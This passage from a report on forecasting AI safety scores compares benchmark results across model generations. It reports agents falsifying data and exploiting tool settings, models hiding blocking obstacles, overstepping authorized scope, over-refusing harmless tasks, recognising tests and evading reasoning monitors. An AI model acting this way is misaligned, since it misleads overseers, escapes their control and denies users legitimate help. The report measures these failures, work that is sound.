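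Each of the 40 scenarios has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only makes the target attractive. A panel of four language models rates every run from 0 to 5, except that no model rates its own runs. A run with a median rating of 3 or more counts as a violation, meaning intentional misconduct.

The researchers ran nine models and their predecessors from 2025 on the same scenarios:

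| Model line | Older model | Newer model | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small: 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2-0905 to K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
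| GLM-4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| Minimax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen, large: 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

The violation rate fell in five model lines and rose in four. Only the increases for Grok and GPT have intervals that exclude zero. With only 40 scenarios, the other seven changes could be noise.

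The results are somewhat better for the average severity of the agents' actions, which fell for GLM, Minimax and Gemini by more than chance would explain. GLM's average roughly halved, from 1.96 to 0.92, although its violation rate hardly changed. A forecaster could reasonably report that GLM made progress on severity but showed no clear change in violation rate.

Scores also depend on the choice of scenarios. The models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the agent had to prepare a journal submission, but in 4.5% when it had to prepare a research grant renewal, a nearly identical task. Replacing a few scenarios could therefore shift every model's score by several points.

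### Four generations of Gemma

Two models per line can't show whether a trend continues. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, measured how often an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. That is just enough for a tiny hindcast. The trend forecast in this table extends the average change so far, in percentage points:

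| Generation | Attack success rate | Trend forecast | Forecast of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | | |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | | 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 39.9% | 33.7% |

The trend forecast missed by 17 points for Gemma 3 and 28 for Gemma 4. A forecast of no change would have missed by 15 and 21. Both methods did badly, but the trend forecast did worse each time, as one would expect for a series without a steady trend.

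Mitra ran the search only three times per generation, too few for any difference between two generations to reach statistical significance. Still, all three runs against Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so the effects of size and generation can't be separated.

Success rates for individual categories changed more than the overall rate, and in opposite directions. For cybercrime, the rate fell from 83% against Gemma 3 to 2% against Gemma 4. For misinformation, it rose from 17% against Gemma 2 to 80% against Gemma 3, and was still 53% against Gemma 4, the safest generation overall.

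The first version of Mitra's paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, but the second counts only harmful replies. Under the old rule, the four rates are 59.4%, 45.5%, 68.7% and 33.9%. The generations rank in the same order under both rules, but comparing Gemma 3's rate from the first version with Gemma 4's from the second would give a fall of 56 points, instead of the 21 points found using the second version for both.

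### Small steps and one large one

Some scores barely change from one model to the next. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions from people who wanted help with digital privacy, safety or security, for example because they had lost access to an account or feared that an abuser was tracking them. Experts wrote a separate marking scheme for each question. The test measures how good the advice is, so a model gains nothing by refusing.

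Scores changed by −3 to +2 points between versions of the same size, except that Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 16 points higher than Qwen 3. For the other model lines, a forecast of no change would have been within 3 points.

Much of the Qwen jump came from better presentation. The marking schemes list delivery faults, such as overwhelming the reader, and Qwen 3's answers had 86% of them, compared with 34% for its successor. The share of expected facts included in the answers rose only from 83% to 88%. A developer can change a model's style in a single release, so there is little reason to extrapolate this kind of gain.

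### An average trend and a single model line

Violation rates can fall steadily across the field even if they change erratically within each model line. The health attendant study fitted the violation rates of 45 open-weight models to size and release date. For models of equal size, the expected rate fell by 13 points for each standard deviation later in release date, or roughly 10 points every six months if the dates are assumed to be evenly spread.

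Individual models, however, typically lay about 15 points above or below the fitted line. Averaging over 45 models reduces that scatter to about 2 points, which makes the decline easy to see. The difference between two models has a scatter of about 21 points, so even with the general decline, a model released six months after another of the same size would be the safer of the two only about two times in three.

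A predecessor's score is a better starting point for a forecast than the field's average. In ODCV-Bench, assuming that each new model would match its predecessor gives an average error of 8.4 points. Assuming that each would match the average of all nine new models, which a real forecaster wouldn't know in advance, gives an error of 12.5 points. The predecessor's score is a rough guide to the next model's rate but gives almost no indication of whether the rate will rise or fall, since the nine changes average only +1.3 points.

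Al Hasan and Biswas also found that refusals were more stable within model families than between them. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, over-refusal on a test about toxic language rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. They conclude that one model represents its family reasonably well as long as the developer keeps the same approach to safety training, but a forecaster usually learns of a change in approach only after the release.

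### Filters in front of the model

A developer can also change a score overnight without changing the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models on harmful requests in four languages, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 because the companies' moderation systems blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so these scores don't show how the models themselves would have responded. The other twelve scored between 0.17 (Mistral Large) and 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5).

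OpenAI's results rise from 0.57 for GPT-4o to 1.00 for GPT-5.5, which on a chart would look like rapid progress in training, but GPT-5.5 also committed violations in 21% of ODCV-Bench runs. A filter that recognizes harmful requests offers little protection when an agent chooses a harmful way to fulfil a harmless request.

Filters make ordinary prediction intervals misleading. Suppose the trend for a line of models points to a score of 0.62 next year, and there is a 30% chance that the developer will add a filter that blocks every test prompt. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 1.00, or 0.73, but the actual score will be either close to 0.62 or exactly 1.00. An 80% interval would have to include both possibilities, so a forecaster does better to state the chance of a filter separately.

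Even a short instruction can cause a jump in a model's score. In the health attendant study, adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of 17 models with high violation rates lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. But the same reminder raised over-refusal in one small medical model, medgemma-4b-it, from 7.0% to 96.3%, which made the model useless as a controller.

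Changing a test can shift scores as much as changing the models. Naphade and colleagues rewrote the prompts of the 2024 version of AIR-Bench. With no change to either model, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and Kimi K2's from 0.81 to 0.62 on the new English prompts. Because the researchers ran both sets of prompts on all 14 models, a forecaster can at least estimate how much the new prompts shifted scores and adjust the older scores.

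### What happened to harmless requests

A falling violation rate is an improvement only if models don't also refuse more harmless requests. In the health attendant study, the researchers rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one. Models refused 11.9% of these on average, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Models that refuse everything therefore can't explain the decline in violations across the field.

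Within the Claude and Gemini lines, however, lower violation rates went with more refusals of harmless instructions. The rank correlation was −0.89 across seven Claude models and −0.82 across seven Gemini models. Among the newest Claude models tested, Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless instructions and Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than other Claude models did. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%, but later Gemini models refused far fewer.

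Biology research provides a more recent example. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models matched sets of protein-design tasks that differed only in how dangerous the target protein or organism was. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The paper also scored each model by subtracting the share of benign tasks it refused from the share of potentially dangerous ones it refused, so a high score means the model distinguishes between the two.

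Claude Opus 4.7's result was 65% lower than those of earlier versions because it refused more benign tasks, and it was no better at catching the dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues attribute refusals by Anthropic's models mainly to the way users access the models, because 99.8% of the refusals cited safety policy and seemed to follow a few fixed templates. Changing the system prompt also moved the Anthropic models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models tested.

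The same update can thus produce quite different results on two tests. Opus 4.7 had no violations on ODCV-Bench but was much worse than its predecessors at distinguishing dangerous from harmless biology. Grok 4.20 had the most violations on ODCV-Bench but the best result of all 19 models on RefusalBench. A forecast of "safety" for either line of models would depend almost entirely on which test the forecaster used.

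Developers sometimes reduce refusals instead. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, people rated the harmfulness of replies from four models and their successors to the same 726 adversarial prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused outright less often than their predecessors, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attacks succeeded against them more often. The other two lines, Pixtral and Qwen, improved slightly. The changes stated in the paper don't match the success rates it reports for each model, so only their direction is usable.

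### Honesty and factual accuracy

There is much less data on honesty. Nobody appears to have published a long series of results from one unchanged test of lying or sycophancy across many generations of a single model line. TruthfulQA can't substitute for such a series, because knowledge raises its scores and the relationship between those scores and model size has already reversed once.

HelpBench offers a short record of factual accuracy, because its marking schemes list both the facts an answer should contain and the errors it should avoid:

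| Model line | Expected facts included | Listed errors made |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 to 4.20 | 89% to 79% | 9% to 13% |
| GLM-4.6 to 5.1 | 83% to 84% | 9% to 8% |
| Qwen 3 to 3.6 Plus | 83% to 88% | 12% to 7% |

Grok became clearly less accurate, but its total score fell by only 3 points because it presented its answers better. Anyone forecasting factual accuracy from the total scores would have missed most of the decline.

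The evidence on lying comes mostly from isolated comparisons between two models. In the Dutch government evaluation described earlier, for example, GPT-5 scored far below the older GPT-4o. ODCV-Bench also partly tests lying, since many of its violations involve inventing or falsifying data. By that measure, Grok and GPT became less honest under pressure, while the changes in the other model lines were too small to interpret.

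When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge records of their own runs, Grok 4.20 rated 46 of its 49 violations as unethical and GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 as unethical, so ignorance of the rules does not explain most of these violations. Better ethical judgement, which tends to come with general capability, would have done little to prevent them. The MASK results showed a similar gap between knowledge and honesty.

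### Unreported obstacles and overstepped limits

A new model can do better than its predecessor on some tests of conduct and worse on others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

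Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make these omissions substantially less common than in the bare model, and OpenAI can change those instructions at any time. A forecast therefore has to specify whether it refers to the rate in Codex or the rate for the bare model.

The previous release had brought a much larger improvement on another test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation of whether a model stays within its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the product, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed this test in light of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models of the time tend to do badly on tests built around a known failure, so the next model has more room to improve than to get worse. A drop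 from 48% to zero on such a test is therefore of little help in predicting the next kind of failure.

### Whether more capable models are better aligned

Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), written by an alignment researcher, is cautiously optimistic. It argues that as models become more capable, they also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. The graphs are "fake" because they sketch the researcher's intuitions instead of plotting data, so they can't be used to estimate a drift or an error bar.

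The trend across 72 models and the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra fit this view. So does part of the evidence in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models and found that attacks succeeded much less often against Gemini 3 Flash than against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The regressions in Grok, GPT and Gemma don't refute the view if it is a claim about the field's average, but they do count against using it to predict the next model in a line.

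Some evidence suggests that greater capability can itself make conduct worse. Tong and colleagues report that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimized for long reasoning was more vulnerable than the base model on several measures. In ODCV-Bench, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had a violation rate of 36.2%, compared with 28.8% for gpt-oss-20b. Li and colleagues explain that the larger model investigated its surroundings more thoroughly, read the source code of its tools and found settings to exploit. But the larger of two Qwen models had a lower violation rate than the smaller one, 28.8% compared with 43.8%, so size doesn't have a consistent effect.

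More importantly, the essay argues that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. It lists adversarial robustness, dishonesty and the exploitation of flawed goals as unsolved problems. A benchmark can improve while harm increases. If the violation rate falls from 4% to 1% while agents take on ten times as many tasks, there will be 2.5 times as many violations. A correct forecast of the rate would miss this increase, because harm also depends on how much people use the models and for what.

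### Models that recognize a test

All these trends rest on the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of cases in real use and in tests it doesn't recognize, but in only 2% of cases in tests it does recognize. If it recognizes one test in five, its measured violation rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognizes four tests in five, the measured rate falls by more than half, to 3.6%, even though behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

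A trend method would treat that improvement as drift and project it forward. The distortion can also go the other way. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may take risks on the basis that nobody can get hurt, and better recognition of simulations would then raise the measured rate.

There are signs that models increasingly recognize when they are being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That evasion weakens one of the hopes in the "four fake graphs" essay, which counts the ability to monitor models with other models among the best news in AI safety. The essay also warns that if models began to scheme, their awareness of their situation would make alignment hard even to measure.

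Correcting a trend for test recognition requires knowing how often models recognize tests and how much their behaviour changes when they do, and the size of that change may differ between models. One partial remedy is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on a simulated deployment with internal traffic from Codex. Tasks taken from real work should give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. But the work people give to Codex changes from month to month, so a series built this way would need some fixed tasks to separate changes in the model from changes in the traffic.

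## Worked error bars for capability and safety scores

The forecasts below apply the error formula from the cost studies to AI scores. They illustrate the method but do not test it, because they cover only a few series and the outcomes are already known.

### A reference case

Suppose a series has a volatility of 0.1, estimated from its last five changes. A 95% interval three periods ahead takes three steps:

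1. Future shocks contribute 3 to the expected squared error, and uncertainty about the drift contributes 3²/5, or 1.8. The sum is 4.8, and its square root is 2.19.
2. With five changes, the Student distribution has four degrees of freedom, and 95% of it lies within 2.78 of zero.
3. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 2.19 × 2.78 = 0.61. Since e^0.61 is 1.84, the interval extends by a factor of about 1.8 either way.

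To allow for autocorrelation, Farmer and Lafond replace t + t²/m, for a window of m changes and a horizon of t periods, with:

[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Setting θ to 0.63 raises the 4.8 to 7.36 and the factor from about 1.8 to 2.1. The formula is only approximate for windows this short.

On the logit scale, the factor applies to the odds. Without autocorrelation, the interval is 35–65% for a central forecast of 50% and 83–94% for a central forecast of 90%.

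The examples below use 80% intervals, because 95% intervals based on three or four changes often cover most of the scale. Unless stated otherwise, they also omit the correction for autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond note that many of their yearly costs are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes positively correlated. This reason for the correction doesn't apply to a benchmark record, which is a single score at one date.

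### Robust accuracy since 2018

The RobustBench leaderboard makes it possible to reconstruct a yearly record for CIFAR-10, with the same limit on changes to the pictures throughout. The table uses the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced for each model:

| Year | Record | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | −0.240 | |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 0.386 | +0.625 |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 0.658 | +0.272 |
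| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.688 | +0.031 |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 0.688 | 0 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 0.899 | +0.210 |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 1.031 | +0.132 |
| 2025 | 73.71% | 1.031 | 0 |
| 2026, to July | 73.71% | 1.031 | 0 |

The record-holders' accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 87.1% in 2018 to 93.7% in 2024, although Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the best classifiers without robustness training reach 99.5%.

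Bunzel also found that none of the leaderboard's 98 robust models for this test dates from after 2024, so the zeros in the last two rows may partly reflect a lack of submissions.

A forecaster at the end of 2023 would have had five changes to work with. A forecast for 2026 goes as follows:

1. The drift is the total change divided by five: (0.899 + 0.240)/5 = 0.228 logits a year.
2. The volatility is the standard deviation of the five changes, 0.251.
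3. The central forecast is 0.899 + 3 × 0.228 = 1.582 logits, or 82.9%.
4. For an 80% interval with five changes, the multiplier is 1.53 instead of 2.78. The half-width is 1.53 × 2.19 × 0.251 = 0.84 logits.
5. Adding and subtracting 0.84 and converting back gives a range of 68–92%.

The outcome, 73.7%, is inside the interval but 9.2 points below the central forecast. A forecast of no change would have missed by only 2.6 points. The interval's success isn't very impressive, since it covers almost a quarter of the scale and includes values below 71%, even though the record already stands at 71.07% and can't fall.

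Lowering the maximum from 100% to the 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues later estimated reduces the central forecast to 80.5%, which is still 6.8 points too high.

A forecast from 2021 has the same problem. Estimated from only three changes, the drift is 0.309 and the volatility is 0.299. The forecast for 2024 is 83.4%, with an 80% interval of 56–95%. The forecast is 9.7 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 7.2 points too low. In both cases, the method projected the fast early gains forward after progress had slowed.

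### Robustness and MMLU from the same starting point

MMLU, the collection of exam questions used in the Hypermind contest, is the capability benchmark for comparison. Its best score rose so quickly that yearly values would leave too few changes before scores approached 100%, so the table uses half-yearly steps. The mid-2021 value is the best score when the contest opened that August.

| Date | MMLU record | Logit | Robust accuracy record | Logit |
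|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | −0.245 | 65.87% | 0.658 |
| Mid-2021 | 49.8% | −0.008 | 66.56% | 0.688 |
| End of 2021 | 60.0% (Gopher) | 0.405 | 66.56% | 0.688 |
| Mid-2022 | 67.5% (Chinchilla) | 0.731 | 66.56% | 0.688 |
| End of 2022 | 75.2% (Flan-PaLM) | 1.109 | 66.56% | 0.688 |
| Mid-2023 | 86.4% (GPT-4) | 1.849 | 70.69% | 0.880 |
| End of 2023 | 90.0% (Gemini Ultra) | 2.197 | 71.07% | 0.899 |

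The two records were almost level in mid-2022, which makes their errors easy to compare in percentage points. These are the forecasts from that date for the end of 2023, three half-years ahead, based on the three preceding changes:

| | MMLU | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per half-year | 0.325 | 0.010 |
| Volatility | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| Trend forecast | 84.6% | 67.2% |
| 80% interval | 78.6–89.2% | 65.4–69.0% |
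| Outcome | 90.0% | 71.1% |
| Error of the trend forecast | 5.4 points too low | 3.8 points too low |
| Error of a no-change forecast | 22.5 points too low | 4.5 points too low |

The trend forecast had a smaller error on robustness than on MMLU, but extrapolating the trend helped much more on MMLU. It reduced the error of a no-change forecast by about three quarters on MMLU and by only about 15% on robustness.

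Both outcomes lie above their 80% intervals. The three MMLU changes happened to be similar (0.24, 0.41 and 0.33), which made the estimated volatility small and the interval narrow. Robust accuracy had barely moved for a year and a half, so its interval was even narrower. Adding autocorrelation of 0.63 raises the upper limit for MMLU to 90.0%, level with the outcome. The upper limit for robustness rises to 69.4%, which is still below the outcome.

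The MMLU result also depends on the testing method. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with five example questions in its prompt, whereas Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% using a procedure that generated 32 worked answers to each question. Without Gemini Ultra's score, the trend forecast would have been only 1.8 points too low, and the outcome would have fallen well inside the interval.

Three half-yearly steps cover only eighteen months, so these forecasts are easier than the three-year forecasts from 2021 and 2023. Shorter steps also don't improve the estimate of the drift, which depends only on the first and last scores. If the random walk is correct, dividing the same years into shorter steps doesn't change the expected error at a given date. It only makes the volatility estimate more reliable, by providing more score changes to estimate it from.

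The robustness forecasts don't have a consistent bias either. The forecasts from 2021 and 2023 were more than 9 points too high, while the one from mid-2022 was too low. Depending on the forecast, anyone using just one could have concluded that trend methods overestimate or underestimate safety progress.

### Four generations of Gemma

The attack success rate rose from 19.0% for Gemma 2 to 33.7% for Gemma 3, then fell to 12.3% for Gemma 4. In logits, these rates are −1.45, −0.68 and −1.96, so the changes are +0.77 and −1.29. The changes have a mean of −0.26 and a standard deviation of 1.46, so the volatility is nearly six times the size of the drift. In Farmer and Lafond's cost data, that ratio is about 0.5 for transistors and 1.5 for solar modules.

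Adding Mitra's figure for Gemma 1, 21.3%, gives a third change of −0.14, a drift of −0.22 and a volatility of 1.03. The ratio of volatility to the size of the drift falls to 4.7. Under the threshold from the cost studies, a trend forecast should beat a no-change forecast only if this ratio is below the square root of the number of changes, which is 1.7 here. The ratio is therefore still far too high for extrapolation to help.

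Mitra's paper contains two other measures of the same four models. One is the older count of every reply that wasn't a refusal. The other is the success rate of 400 standard harmful prompts before the automated search improved them. That rate was 5.2% for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, 11.3% for Gemma 3 and 4.6% for Gemma 4.

| Measure | Drift per generation | Volatility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies after the search | −0.22 | 1.03 | 4.7 |
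| All replies that weren't refusals | −0.35 | 1.22 | 3.5 |
| Harmful replies to the 400 standard prompts | −0.04 | 0.91 | 21 |

The volatility is close to 1 on all three measures, so the automated search alone doesn't explain it. The ratio varies much more because its denominator, the drift, is close to zero, which exaggerates small differences.

For the next Gemma generation, the first row gives a central forecast of 10%, with an 80% interval of 1–52% and a 95% interval of less than 0.1% to 95%. The width of the 95% interval appropriately reflects the uncertainty from three erratic changes, but the interval rules out almost nothing.

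### Nine model lines in ODCV-Bench

Li and colleagues measured only one change for each of their nine model lines, so none of the lines has a volatility of its own. Pooling the changes gives a rough estimate, assuming that every line has the same drift and volatility. The changes in the logit of the violation rate are:

| Model line | Change in logits |
|---|---|
| GPT | +1.39 |
| Grok | +0.93 |
| Qwen, small | +0.19 |
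| Kimi | +0.06 |
| GLM | −0.27 |
| Minimax | −0.28 |
| Qwen, large | −0.30 |
| Gemini Pro | −0.47 |
| Claude Opus | Undefined, because the newer model had no violations |

Grok had the largest increase in percentage points, but GPT has the largest in logits because it started from a much lower rate.

The eight defined changes have a mean of +0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.67, so the volatility is 4.3 times the drift. With eight changes, extrapolation helps only when this ratio is below 2.8. For a new model whose predecessor had a violation rate of 30%, these figures give a central forecast of 33% and an 80% interval of 16–58%.

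Including Claude Opus requires adding a small constant to the counts, because the logit of zero is undefined. A common choice is to add half a violation and half a clean run to each model's count. The change for Opus is then −1.1, and the average over all nine lines is +0.01. Adding 0.05 instead of 0.5 makes the change −3.1 and the average −0.20. Whether violations appear to rise or fall on average therefore depends on an arbitrary constant and its effect on one very safe model.

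The following table puts the series side by side. For costs, attack success and violations, a negative drift is an improvement.

| Series | Step | Drift | Volatility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU record, 2020–2023 | Year | +0.81 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| Transistor costs | Year | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Robust accuracy record, 2018–2023 | Year | +0.23 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Solar module prices | Year | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
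| ODCV-Bench, eight model lines | Model update | +0.15 | 0.67 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 1 to 4 | Generation | −0.22 | 1.03 | 4.7 |

The robustness record was about as volatile as the MMLU record. Its ratio is higher because it rose much more slowly, and the same volatility makes slow progress harder to forecast than fast progress.

The last two rows need more caution because they follow individual model lines, while the MMLU and robustness rows follow record scores, which don't show setbacks. Capability scores can also fall within a model line, as the CyberGym score did by 0.52 logits from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. A fair comparison would need capability scores for the same model lines over the same generations.

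### Noise from small tests

The formula treats measurement noise as if it were real change in the technology. How much this matters varies widely between tests.

Sampling noise is negligible for robust accuracy. With 10,000 test images, a score of 73.7% has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, or 0.02 logits, compared with a yearly volatility of 0.25 logits.

ODCV-Bench has only 40 scenarios. The standard error of each change, inferred from the width of its 95% interval, ranges from about 1 point for Claude Opus to 8 points for the small Qwen models. The average squared standard error is 42 and the variance of the nine changes is 126, so sampling noise accounts for about a third of the variance. Without that noise, the standard deviation of the changes would be about 9.2 points instead of 11.2, so most of the unpredictability would remain even with a very large set of similar scenarios.

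The noise for Gemma comes from differences between the three runs of the automated search, whose success rates against Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%. This noise accounts for about a sixth of the variance in the changes, according to a rough calculation from the spread between runs.

Unlike a real shock, noise in one score does not carry over to the next. If Gemma 2's true rate was 25% and the test happened to give 19%, the 6-point error would not affect Gemma 3's score. The formula assumes that it would, so it exaggerates how quickly uncertainty grows with the horizon. Noise also tends to make a rise follow a fall, which makes successive changes negatively correlated, whereas the correction of 0.63 from the cost data assumes they are positively correlated.

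A score of zero can be particularly misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in any of the 40 scenarios, but Li and colleagues calculate that this is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 8.8% on scenarios of the same kind.

### Changes of grader and attack

A model's score depends partly on which model grades it. Li and colleagues excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of its own runs. Those ratings would have given it a violation rate of 38.8%, compared with 43.8% from the other judges. That 5-point difference is more than half the average change between a model and its successor.

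Grading errors don't necessarily cancel in comparisons between model generations. Mitra had a larger language model check 46 replies that the original grader had called harmful, and it agreed on 34. It confirmed 18 of 21 replies about cybercrime but only 5 of 10 about copyright. Cybercrime made up much of Gemma 3's failures and almost none of Gemma 4's, so a stricter grader might lower the two models' failure rates by different proportions. The original grader had scored all the checked replies highly, so the agreement rate may not hold for the rest.

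A better attack can cause an equivalent problem for robustness scores by lowering them. One 2021 model on RobustBench scored 71.28% under the standard set of attacks, but an additional attack reduced that to 64.20%. A forecaster who had accepted the higher score as the 2021 record would have predicted 88.7% for 2024 instead of 83.4%, which was already too high.

Weaker testing, by contrast, raises scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of the standard attacks, uses a quarter of the test images, and reports scores about half a point above those on the leaderboard. The record has risen by an average of 1.3 points a year since 2020, so combining results from the two procedures could overstate or understate progress by several months.

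### Choosing a series after seeing it

People tend to extrapolate series that already look like trends. A score with no drift that is equally likely to rise or fall each time still has a one-in-eight chance of improving three times in a row. Among twenty independent benchmarks like this, two or three would show such a run. A forecaster who picked those and ignored the rest would find a convincing trend with a small estimated volatility, and the formula would give narrow intervals around a drift that doesn't exist.

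Even within a single study, someone could also find evidence that safety is improving or that it is getting worse, depending on the measure they choose. In ODCV-Bench, all the clear changes in violation rate are increases, while most of the clear changes in average severity are decreases. GPT's increase in violation rate is clear, but its increase in severity is not, because the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.74 and so includes zero.

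### Breaks in the trend

The formula also assumes constant drift, but the robustness record rose by 0.45 logits a year from 2018 to 2020 and by only 0.06 a year from 2020 to 2026. A forecast from 2023 based on all five changes gives 82.9% for 2026, while one based on only the three latest changes gives 75.8%, just 2.1 points too high.

That shorter window looks sensible only in hindsight. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge clear breaks in trend for some of their technologies, but they find that breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts, and that longer windows gave smaller errors. A forecaster in 2023 who followed this evidence from the cost data would have used all five changes and made the worse forecast.
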